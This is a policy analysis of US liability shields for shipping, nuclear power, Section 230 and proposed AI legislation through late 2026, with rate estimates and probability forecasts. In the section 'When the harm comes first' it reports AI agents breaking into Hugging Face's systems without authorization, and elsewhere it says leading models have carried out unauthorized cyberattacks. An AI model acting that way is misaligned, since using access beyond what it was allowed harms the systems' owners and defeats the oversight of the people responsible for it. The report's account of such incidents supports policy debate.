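Congress seems unlikely to make firms pay substantially more unless they can afford it, because it rarely imposes costs that it expects to bankrupt an industry it has chosen to protect. But ability to pay is clearly not enough. The first time Congress narrowed each of the three shields, somebody had also identified a specific gap in what victims could recover. For ships, the gap was a $20,000 fund for 135 deaths; for reactors, it was the problem of proving fault; and for Section 230, it was a court ruling that referred trafficking victims to Congress for a remedy. This pattern is easy to find in hindsight, and critics have pointed to equally specific gaps in shields that Congress left alone.

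### A crude rate

The table allows a rough estimate of how often shields are narrowed for the first time. The five main shields went 84, 9, 38, 32 and 22 years without being narrowed, a total of 185 shield-years. Three of them were then narrowed, which gives a rate of 3/185, or about 1.6% a year for each shield.

The result depends on several choices that could reasonably have gone the other way.

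| Choice | First narrowings | Shield-years | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five main shields, dates as above | 3 | 185 | 1.6% |
| Leave out Section 230 | 2 | 163 | 1.2% |
| Leave out ships | 2 | 101 | 2.0% |
| Date the first shipping narrowing to 1871 | 3 | 121 | 2.5% |
| Date the first Section 230 narrowing to 2008 | 3 | 175 | 1.7% |
| Add vaccines, Year 2000 failures and firearms | 3 | 250 | 1.2% |
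| Add them and count the 2019 Connecticut ruling | 4 | 243 | 1.6% |

Later narrowings came at a similar pace. The nuclear changes of 1975 and 1988 and the small-vessel exception of 2022 bring the total to six in the five shields' combined 344 years, or 1.7% per shield per year.

These figures mostly reuse the same few events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. With only three narrowings, a standard 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.7%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one narrowing is therefore between about 3% and 38%.

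Even that range assumes that the cases are a fair sample and that the rate is the same for every shield in every year, and both assumptions are probably wrong. These are well-known laws, and fights over narrowing help make a law well known. The copyright safe harbor and the implant suppliers' law, both from 1998, would add 56 shield-years and apparently no nationwide narrowing, which would lower the main rate to 1.2%. Ships account for 45% of the years in the main estimate, and most of those years came before Congress regulated much of the economy. The delays of 9, 22 and 84 years also differ too much for an average to describe any of them well.

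All narrowings also count equally in the rate, though their effects differ. The 1975 law eventually moved $400 million of potential liability from taxpayers to reactor owners. The 2018 law opened platforms to suits by trafficking victims, but three years later nobody had won damages under it.

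## The race with China in AI liability and preemption proposals

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a liability shield for AI developers, but it had several proposals before it. Some would displace state AI statutes and still let injured people sue, while others would bar those lawsuits. Supporters tended to call both kinds preemption, and opponents tended to call both immunity.

The findings in a bill that has not passed are only its sponsors' reasons for passing it, so they are about as strong evidence of race framing as a floor speech.

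### The ten-year pause on state laws

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. The bill imposed no duties on developers in return. It listed "civil liability" among the requirements states could not impose on AI, but exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. The bill would therefore probably have allowed a negligence suit over a defective chatbot, but it would have blocked a state law creating a special claim against AI developers.

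Supporters made the race argument openly. That month, Thierer had urged a House subcommittee to adopt such a pause to stay ahead of China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, had held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race." But none of the pause's terms depended on a rival, and it protected foreign companies' AI as well as American companies'.

In late June Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version of the AI moratorium. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called it "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She said it would give Meta and TikTok a "get out of jail free card" while parents and school districts were suing social media companies.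 Her argument was about children, but TikTok's parent company was Chinese, so a measure meant to help beat China might have protected one of China's best-known technology firms.

Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, arguing that Congress should protect children and performers before it stopped states from doing so. The Senate then removed the pause by the 99-to-1 vote that Dorsey recalls. That margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, but the race argument still had not kept the Republican majority united.

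Cruz tried again in September with a draft bill for a regulatory "sandbox" and a "light-touch" framework that could preempt state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attacked the wider preemption effort that month in *A New Section 230* (2025), warning that preemption would insulate AI companies from "state-level liability and consumer remedies." A clause that displaced tort law would do that, but the House pause had mostly left tort law alone. Carson's objection about timing is stronger. He accepts that one national rulebook could make sense if it contained real duties, but the pause would have removed state rules before Congress had written any federal ones.

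### The December 2025 order and the White House framework

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 opens by referring to a race with unnamed adversaries for supremacy in AI. The order made it federal policy to sustain "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework," as quoted in Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of those laws. The order set no duties for developers. An executive order can't repeal a state statute or bar a private suit, so injured people kept the claims they had.

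On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a list of recommendations called the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, states could still enforce their fraud, consumer protection and child safety laws under the framework, but could not regulate AI development or hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models."

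The ban on liability for third parties' use would work as an immunity, although the White House presented it as part of preemption. Suppose a criminal uses a model to imitate a company's finance director and steals $5 million, and the developer had left out a cheap safeguard against that fraud. Today the defrauded company can argue in state court that the developer should have foreseen the misuse, but the framework would bar that argument. The company might well lose even under current law because, as Tran notes, the law does not usually hold companies responsible for what others do with lawfully sold products.

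The clause would matter most in the disasters that frontier safety bills address, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. It would matter less in cases like *Garcia*, where the chatbot's own user died and the complaint was about the app's design. Ball's 2025 proposal would have made similar protection depend on private certification, but Tran's account of the White House framework mentions no such condition.

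Tran expects the effect to appear in state legislatures before it appears in courts. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a crisis-prevention protocol, which is plainly a design rule. A law requiring developers to keep monitoring how people use a model would be easier to challenge as liability for users' conduct, so legislators might keep to narrow rules.

The White House argued that "discordant" state laws would hurt American competitiveness. This is mainly a complaint about differing state rules, and complying with fifty sets of them would cost a developer just as much if China had no AI industry.

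### Immunity with conditions

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, the first federal bill built around immunity for AI developers. It covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use with clients. If such a tool made an error, the client could still sue the professional but generally not the developer. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical descriptions of the model and document its known limits. It would lose immunity for recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

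The bill is a conditional safe harbor, which is reasonable where the professional can check the AI's output. A radiologist who rereads a scan can catch a missed tumor, and probably carries malpractice insurance. The safe harbor is harder to justify for errors that a careful professional would also miss, because the professional was not negligent, the developer is immune, and the patient may have nobody to sue. Lummis defended the bill as a way to get developers to disclose more while keeping professionals responsible for their advice, and neither reason depends on China.

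An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from lawsuits over "critical harms." These include death or serious injury to at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To qualify, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026.

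This design starts protecting developers from liability at the level of harm where precautions would be worth most. A developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, while one whose carelessness caused $1.1 billion could owe nothing. A defender could argue that only losses of that size threaten to bankrupt a developer, and that published reports help outsiders spot danger early. That would be a good case for a cap on liability or for compulsory insurance, either of which would leave victims with some compensation.

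### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the bill that followed

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed federal proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy the models.

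Ordinary negligence law does not specifically regulate AI development, so most damages suits would probably survive preemption. A state statute imposing strict liability on companies for how they train models would be more likely to be preempted. After *Durnell*, in which the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict as a state labeling requirement, defendants would have a reason to test how broadly courts will read the preemption language.

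The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the main duties largely mirror those in recent state laws. Developers would thus get uniform rules for three years with few new duties, while states would lose the power to go further.

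Both sponsors talked about American leadership. Obernolte said the draft "ensures the United States continues to lead the world in AI." Trahan said it addressed the risks "without smothering American innovation" and would let the country set the global standard. Neither sponsor named a rival in these statements. Trahan's argument could also support stricter rules, since a country can set a global standard by having the best rules.

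Carson called the draft bill's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the bill the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it.

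In July Obernolte put forward a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly preserves general laws that do not target AI developers and state laws protecting minors. That wording would make it hard for a developer to argue that the act barred an ordinary negligence suit. A state strict-liability law might also survive, because compensation for harm is not one of the three areas. But the section on state laws has no sunset clause, so its limits on state authority, though narrower, would be permanent.

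The bill would also have a licensed independent verification organization assess whether the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

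The bill's definition of an acceptable level of risk is weaker than it appears, because mitigation is adequate whenever a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits and $10 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and a $100 million precaution would halve the harm. Under Learned Hand's test, the developer should take the precaution because it costs less than the $5 billion of expected harm it prevents. Under the bill's definition, the model is acceptable without it. This is a good reason to keep negligence suits, in which a victim could still argue that the developer should have paid for the precaution.

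The verification organizations would get immunity, though developers would not. Nobody could sue a licensed organization over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the organization's willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. As a matter of law, an organization that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

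The practical argument for this immunity is that a small auditing firm could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, so without protection perhaps nobody would do the work. The firm could also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. But license reviews depend on the regulator noticing a problem, and there would be no victims' lawsuits to help reveal it. To address the conflict of interest that troubled Boeing's delegated inspectors, the bill includes independence rules and a yearly GAO report on whether the auditors are independent of the industry.

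The *FRONTIER Act* has no findings section, and its stated purpose is federal oversight. The argument about a race with China may have helped persuade members to negotiate, but it does not appear in the bill's text.

### A duty of care in the Senate

Meanwhile, senators were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September 11 Reuters report based on accounts from aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

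The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would help or hurt victims. Victims would benefit if they could sue for a breach of the duty, but they would be worse off than before if only the government could enforce it and the bill overrode state damages claims as well as state AI statutes.

The talks involved Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. China does not appear in the reported terms, and Cruz publicly described work on biological and nuclear dangers. His emphasis had changed a good deal since the hearing on winning the race.

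By September 29 the negotiations had stopped. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told reporters, adding that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had traced the trouble to disagreement over how far the bill should go. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, added pressure from outside the talks by asking leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

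### Bills to make suing easier

Hawley had also joined Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on a bill that would expand developers' liability. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about what the product does. Developers would also be strictly liable for defects that made a product unreasonably dangerous, including when someone misused it in a foreseeable way. The White House framework would bar states from allowing many of those misuse claims.

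Under the bill, plaintiffs would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the danger, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A jury could sometimes infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred. Complying with safety regulations would help a developer's defense but not guarantee its success. Developers could not use their terms of service to unreasonably limit their liability. The bill has no sunset clause, allows states to keep stronger protections, and would apply to harm that occurred before it passed.

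The bill's findings list "ensuring the competitiveness of the United States" among the benefits of product liability, but they name no rival, so this is not race framing. Unlike the proposals to relieve developers of liability, however, the bill has clauses aimed at foreign firms. A foreign developer could not deploy its product in the United States until it had appointed an agent there to receive lawsuits.

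If a court still could not reach the developer, the American company using its model could be liable in its place. That rule might matter more than the registration. A start-up that builds on a Chinese model could have to pay for the model's defects. If it used an American model and had not modified or misused it, it could usually ask the court to dismiss it from the case, as long as the developer was solvent. Liability would then give American developers an advantage at home. This weakens the common claim that foreign rivals escape the burden of liability, although a judgment in Ohio would not be easy to collect in Beijing just because the developer had an agent to accept court papers.

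*S. 2937* went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Durbin is retiring when the current Congress ends, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it.

Some campaigners consider even this bill too easy on developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill imposing strict liability on frontier developers. The institute compared frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. It argued that "victims can't prove what they can't see," because the companies hold the records of their design and training choices. It also said developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, a practice the Durbin-Hawley bill would restrict.

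The point about proof is persuasive for a catastrophe, and Congress accepted a similar one for reactors in 1966. The weakness is that a developer could be judgment-proof, because the damages from a disaster that killed thousands could exceed what even a large company is worth. Without compulsory insurance or an industry fund, victims could recover little even if they won every case.

On October 7, 2026, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Sen. Maria Cantwell published a plan the same day that calls for enforceable federal standards, continuous testing, and an independent audit before a developer can release a covered model, as described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for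 Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The plan also includes accountability for developers, according to Stiffler (2026) in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. Because Cantwell's plan is a set of principles rather than a bill, it does not settle who could sue or for how much.

Cantwell appealed to American leadership as readily as the sponsors of preemption did. She said that America could lead the world with systems that were "not only more capable, but safer and more secure." Her argument is close to Dorsey's conservative one that the United States will win by making AI that people can trust.

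In March, Cantwell said she wanted a federal standard that "sustains innovation" and gives people real assurance about safety, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). Libertarians replied that her October plan did not go far enough. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute," because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. His argument, like the White House's, does not depend on there being a foreign competitor.

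### How much of this is race framing

The table covers the main proposals. The last column grades the public case for each one by the test used for the older laws.

| Proposal | Effect on damages suits | Duties in return | Expiry | Race framing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House pause, May 2025 | Blocks special state claims against AI; most ordinary suits survive | None | 10 years | Strong in speeches and testimony |
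| Lummis bill, June 2025 | Immunity for errors in professional use | Publish technical documents | None | Little |
| Durbin-Hawley bill, September 2025 | Creates new federal claims | Not a shield | None | None in findings, but clauses on foreign firms |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | None | None | Mild: unnamed adversaries |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Bars state claims over third parties' unlawful use | None tied to the protection | None stated | Weak: competitiveness |
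| Illinois SB 3444, April 2026 | Bars many suits over the largest harms | Publish safety reports | None reported | None reported |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Most ordinary suits probably survive | Risk plans and audits | 3 years | Weak: leadership |
| *FRONTIER Act*, July 2026 | Ordinary suits survive; auditors get immunity | Risk plans, audits and emergency orders | None | None in text |
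| Senate draft, September 2026 | Depends on unpublished text | Duty of care; government can block release | Not reported | None reported |

No AI proposal has relied on the race argument as fully as the 1988 rocket law did. Companies arguing for that law named their rivals, and Congress cited the "competitive edge" in its findings. The rhetoric for the 2025 pause on state AI laws was equally strong, but it appeared only in testimony and speeches. The proposals closest to true immunity, in Illinois and in the Lummis bill, relied least on the race argument.

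The fullest race argument against AI liability came earlier, in response to a bill that would have removed AI from Section 230's protection. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal tried to pass it in December 2023. Erwin's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Bill Threatens National Security* predicted that the AI industry would shrink in the United States and move to the United Arab Emirates or China. It argued that the United States would then lose the AI arms race and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would become more likely.

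Erwin named the rival, the mechanism and the consequence, which few people making the argument since have done. But the mechanism is weak. Erwin wrote that companies would be liable for anything people used their tools for, when a company that loses an immunity is only subject to ordinary law again. OpenAI won *Walters* under ordinary libel law, without using Section 230.

Between 2025 and 2026, officials began to talk less about beating China and more about leading the world. Their public statements fit two explanations. One is that the 2026 drafts needed votes from Democrats, who had seen the race argument used to justify a pause that imposed no duties. The other is that worries about catastrophic risk had grown, which made speed a less attractive reason for a bill.

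### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that they were preparing bills to require independent testing of advanced systems, strengthen consumer protection, and possibly clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. Reuters did not identify a specific bill, and "clarify" could mean creating a new right to sue or limiting an existing one.

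The president would still have to sign whatever they passed, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. In September he still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Any federal bills from 2025 and 2026 that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under committee chairs from the other party.

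## What the past cases predict for AI

Forecasts about AI liability usually start by comparing AI with an older industry. Carson compares it with internet services, and others compare it with nuclear power. Such a comparison is useful evidence only if the features AI shares with the older industry helped determine what Congress did. AI and rocket companies both have Chinese competitors, for example, but the insurance shortage explains the form of the rocket shield better than foreign competition does. Chinese competition is therefore weak evidence of what an AI shield would look like.

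### AI compared with reactors, rockets and websites

The table compares AI with three industries at the time Congress protected them. The three leading American developers are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Stan, Reuters named them as the companies a Senate draft would cover.

| Feature | Nuclear power, 1957 | Rockets, 1988 | Internet services, 1996 | AI, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
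| Worst harm | About $7 billion in damage and 3,400 deaths, by one estimate | Up to about $2 billion, by the limits Congress set | Libel and other harm to individuals | Anything from one false statement to mass deaths |
| Who is hurt | People near the plant | People under the flight path | Users and the people they write about | Users, people the output describes, and strangers |
| Private insurance | $60 million per plant | Expensive and too small | Not an issue in the House debate | Pilot policies for chatbot errors, untested for catastrophes |
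| Firms | A few utilities and reactor builders | A few, at risk of ruin | A few large services and many small sites | Three rich leaders and many start-ups using their models |
| Regulator | Licensed each plant | Licensed each launch | None for users' posts | No licensing agency |
| Harm before the shield | None from commercial reactors | None to the public | A few libel disputes | Lawsuits over a suicide, libel and hacking |

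When Congress passed the nuclear law in 1957 and the rocket law in 1988, it expected that rare accidents could cost more than a firm could pay, so it combined private insurance with public money. AI's worst case is similar, because a biological attack planned with a model's help could cost more than any developer is worth. If Congress writes a shield for AI catastrophes, the earlier laws suggest that it will arrange for someone to pay the victims. The Illinois bill, which would give developers immunity for the largest harms, has no close precedent in those laws.

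Everyday AI harms are more like those of internet services. A chatbot that falsely says someone was convicted of bribery harms one person, and a large developer can afford to compensate them. But Congress's reason for granting immunity in 1996 mostly doesn't apply, because it was protecting companies that screened other people's posts, while a developer's own model writes the text.

AI has no licensing agency, which is another reason for caution. When the Supreme Court upheld the cap on nuclear liability in 1978, it relied on independent regulation to keep plants safe. An AI shield enacted today would weaken lawsuits before Congress had created comparable regulation to replace them.

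Tran of the London School of Economics sorts risks by their complexity and by how long the response takes. Nuclear accidents fit one category, in which the harm is fairly easy to identify but lasts a long time. AI can cause harm in every category, including sudden crises that spread like a financial panic. A liability scheme copied from nuclear power would therefore cover only some of the harms AI might cause.

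### When the harm comes first

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 29, the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit but acknowledges that the breach was serious. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

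The group wants an injunction against unauthorized access, not damages, so a shield that limited only damages would not stop its case.

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI the next day. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, summarized his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He wants developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. Senators disagreed about the race argument that slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026).

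Immunity is harder to vote for with AI than it was with the internet or nuclear power. Nobody spoke for future victims when the House debated internet immunity in 1995, and no commercial reactor had hurt anyone when Congress capped nuclear damages. AI's critics can already point to particular injuries, and they have allies who run committees. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) also cites a Reuters poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress take AI's risks too lightly.

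But earlier harm doesn't always prevent a shield. Lawsuits over injuries that had already happened led Congress to protect the makers of vaccines, light aircraft and firearms. Congress has never narrowed any of those shields, perhaps because it had already heard the victims' complaints when it passed the laws, and later injuries of the same kind gave it little new information.

Vaccine and aircraft makers could also show that they were abandoning their products, whereas the leading AI developers show no sign of doing so. The early harm therefore makes broad AI immunity less likely to pass, but if it passed, it might be unusually hard to narrow. The claim that it would be hard to narrow is tentative because it rests on only three such cases.

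### Carson's warning about a second Section 230

Carson gave the fullest version of his argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026. In *Learning From Section 230*, he calls Section 230 a "meta-law," meaning a law that decides who will govern an industry instead of how. His argument has four premises:

1. Congress protected internet services before it could foresee what they would become.
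2. The immunity kept courts from developing rules about platforms' liability, and it blocked states from trying their own.
3. The law then became almost impossible to correct.
4. Preempting state AI laws without a federal replacement would do the same thing.

The history supports the first two premises well. The third is somewhat overstated, since Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018 and courts have since allowed suits over product design. But those changes came more than 20 years after the law passed, and the exception did little to help victims in its first years.

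The fourth premise is the weakest. Carson told senators that the preemption proposals so far amounted to a federal immunity that would stop states from applying their tort law. But the 2025 House pause exempted general laws, so most ordinary negligence suits would have survived it. His description better fits the White House framework released two days after he testified, which would bar claims against developers over other people's unlawful use of their models. It could also fit a vaguely worded bill if courts read preemption as broadly as the Supreme Court did in *Durnell*.

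More than two dozen organizations also urged the Senate to reject preemption, according to Carson's own group (MacKenzie, *ARI President Brad Carson Urges Congress Not to Repeat Section 230’s Mistakes*).

Carson would accept federal preemption of state rules in exchange for a real federal framework. That framework could include liability standards that agencies can update, safe harbors for developers that pass outside audits, and compulsory insurance priced according to a system's capability and risk. He disagrees with many supporters of preemption about what developers should have to do in return.

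### The case for extending immunity

David Inserra draws the opposite lesson in a February 2026 paper for the Cato Institute. He argues that Section 230 let small companies end weak lawsuits before they became ruinous. A motion to dismiss usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while discovery and a trial can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thinks many judges will find that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI, so the industry "may require additional legal protections to fully develop." He adds that constraining American companies would not slow their Chinese rivals.

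Inserra cites a 2019 study by Techdirt founder Mike Masnick in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music start-ups. Section 230 protected the social media companies, while the music companies had only the weaker copyright safe harbor. But music services also have to license songs from record companies, so comparing the two rates can't isolate the effect of immunity.

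R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* made a similar argument against the 2023 Hawley-Blumenthal bill. It said Section 230 had probably produced more economic growth than any other provision Congress had enacted in recent decades, and noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American. It warned that AI companies "could not operate at all" if they were liable for what users made their models write.

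Both organizations' weakest premise is that AI needs immunity to grow. The industry has grown even though developers have never had a settled right to Section 230's protection, and the lawmakers who wrote it say it doesn't cover AI output. Defenders could fairly reply that courts have not yet imposed very large damages on developers, and that a start-up using someone else's model could be ruined by a lawsuit that Google could easily afford. That would justify protecting small firms or making weak suits cheaper to dismiss, but not immunity for the leading developers.

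Inserra also concedes that courts might have developed rules similar to Section 230 without Congress. If he is right, the statute deserves less credit for the industry's success. Carson describes a similar view, that courts could have worked out the rules for users' posts case by case, but doesn't choose between it and the view that courts read a defensible law too broadly.

R Street's evidence about foreign rivals is also a problem for its argument. It said America had lost its lead in open models to the United Arab Emirates within a month, but American developers had whatever protection Section 230 gave AI throughout that month. The example shows that a rival can catch up quickly, which is not evidence that immunity keeps rivals behind.

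### A nuclear model for AI insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes a scheme for AI based on the liability rules for nuclear power. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Within the supply chain, only the developer would be liable, even without proof of fault. Congress would cap the developer's liability and require insurance.

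Trout argues that a high cap with compulsory insurance can leave victims better off than unlimited liability. Suppose an AI disaster does $300 billion of harm and the developer is worth $50 billion. Without insurance, victims can recover at most $50 billion. With a fully insured cap of $200 billion, they can recover the full $200 billion. Trout thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would mostly make developers do less rather than take more care.

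Insurance would also counter what Trout calls a winner's curse, in which the developers that most underestimate a danger may move fastest and succeed. A premium would charge them for that danger before anything goes wrong.

Nuclear insurers have reasons to improve safety that most insurers lack. Because they pool their cover, a competitor can't take advantage of the safety research they pay for. They also send engineers to inspect plants. Utilities that belong to an industry-owned insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. The institute once helped force out a utility's top executives by showing the utility's board and the federal regulator the warnings those executives had ignored.

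Trout's weakest premise is that insurers could do the same for AI on a large enough scale. After almost 70 years of experience, private insurers cover an American nuclear site for up to $500 million, and a $200 billion cap would be 400 times as large. Reactor owners solve this problem by sharing the cost of an accident across 95 reactors. If the three leading AI developers split $200 billion equally, each would owe about $67 billion, and the one responsible for the disaster might be bankrupt.

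The government would probably have to cover most of the rest. Trout expects it to back risks that private insurers can't cover, and says insurance cannot fully replace regulation. Tran asks why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, doesn't clearly provide a public good. Supporters could answer that taxpayers would face pressure to help after a disaster anyway, and that a scheme agreed beforehand could at least charge developers for the coverage.

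A model is also harder to inspect than a reactor, and few insurers have experience judging how a developer trains and tests its models. No major accident has tested the nuclear scheme.

Even so, nuclear power is the best precedent for AI catastrophes if Congress copies the later version of the law, in which reactor owners share the cost. The 1957 version left most of the cost to taxpayers. No such scheme seems necessary for ordinary AI injuries, where the developer can pay and the victim can often identify what went wrong.

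### Fast progress and slow legislation

Congress first narrowed the nuclear shield after nine years, Section 230 after 22 and the shipping cap after 84. A similar delay could leave an AI shield unchanged while the technology changes a great deal. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), people two years earlier knew AI mainly for simple tasks such as finding information and making images. Today's leading models solve complex problems on their own and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Even the shortest delay, nine years, is more than four times as long as that change took.

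The delay before a shield is narrowed usually has two parts, the time until serious harm appears and the time legislators then take to respond. Faster AI progress probably shortens the first part, because more capable systems reach more people sooner. It does much less to speed up elections, trials and committee votes. In 2026 Cruz canceled a committee vote on AI before the August recess, said in September that one might follow, and then said it would have to wait until after the election. Congress rarely moves quickly, though it did repeal the liability protection for makers of vaccine ingredients after three months.

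The old cases are therefore a poor guide to when AI will cause serious harm, but a better guide to how long Congress will take to respond. If AI keeps improving at this rate, each year of delay will matter more, which is a good reason to keep any liability shield short. The ten-year pause that the House passed in 2025 would have lasted until about 2035. In 2026, the bipartisan House draft proposed only three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

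### Predictions and how they could fail

The probabilities below are judgments based on the earlier cases and current politics. "Broad immunity" means a federal law that bars most injury suits against developers of general-purpose AI. A "disaster" means at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage that investigators or a court attribute to an AI system the shield covers.

| Prediction | Probability | What would count against it |
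| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress does not enact broad immunity by the end of 2028 | 95% | Such a law passes |
| If Congress enacts any shield for AI developers by then, it includes duties or an expiry date | 90% | The shield has neither |
| An appeals court or state supreme court narrows that shield before Congress does | 70% | Congress amends it first |
| After a disaster, Congress or the U.S. Supreme Court narrows the shield within five years | 55% | Five years pass without a nationwide change |
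| By the end of 2028, no federal appeals court holds that Section 230 protects a developer from libel its own model composed | 85% | One does |

**Broad immunity.** Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 through the end of 2028. Lori Trahan plans a bill clarifying that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act in harmful ways, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Some Republicans also want more liability, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a pause that would have limited lawsuits less than immunity would.

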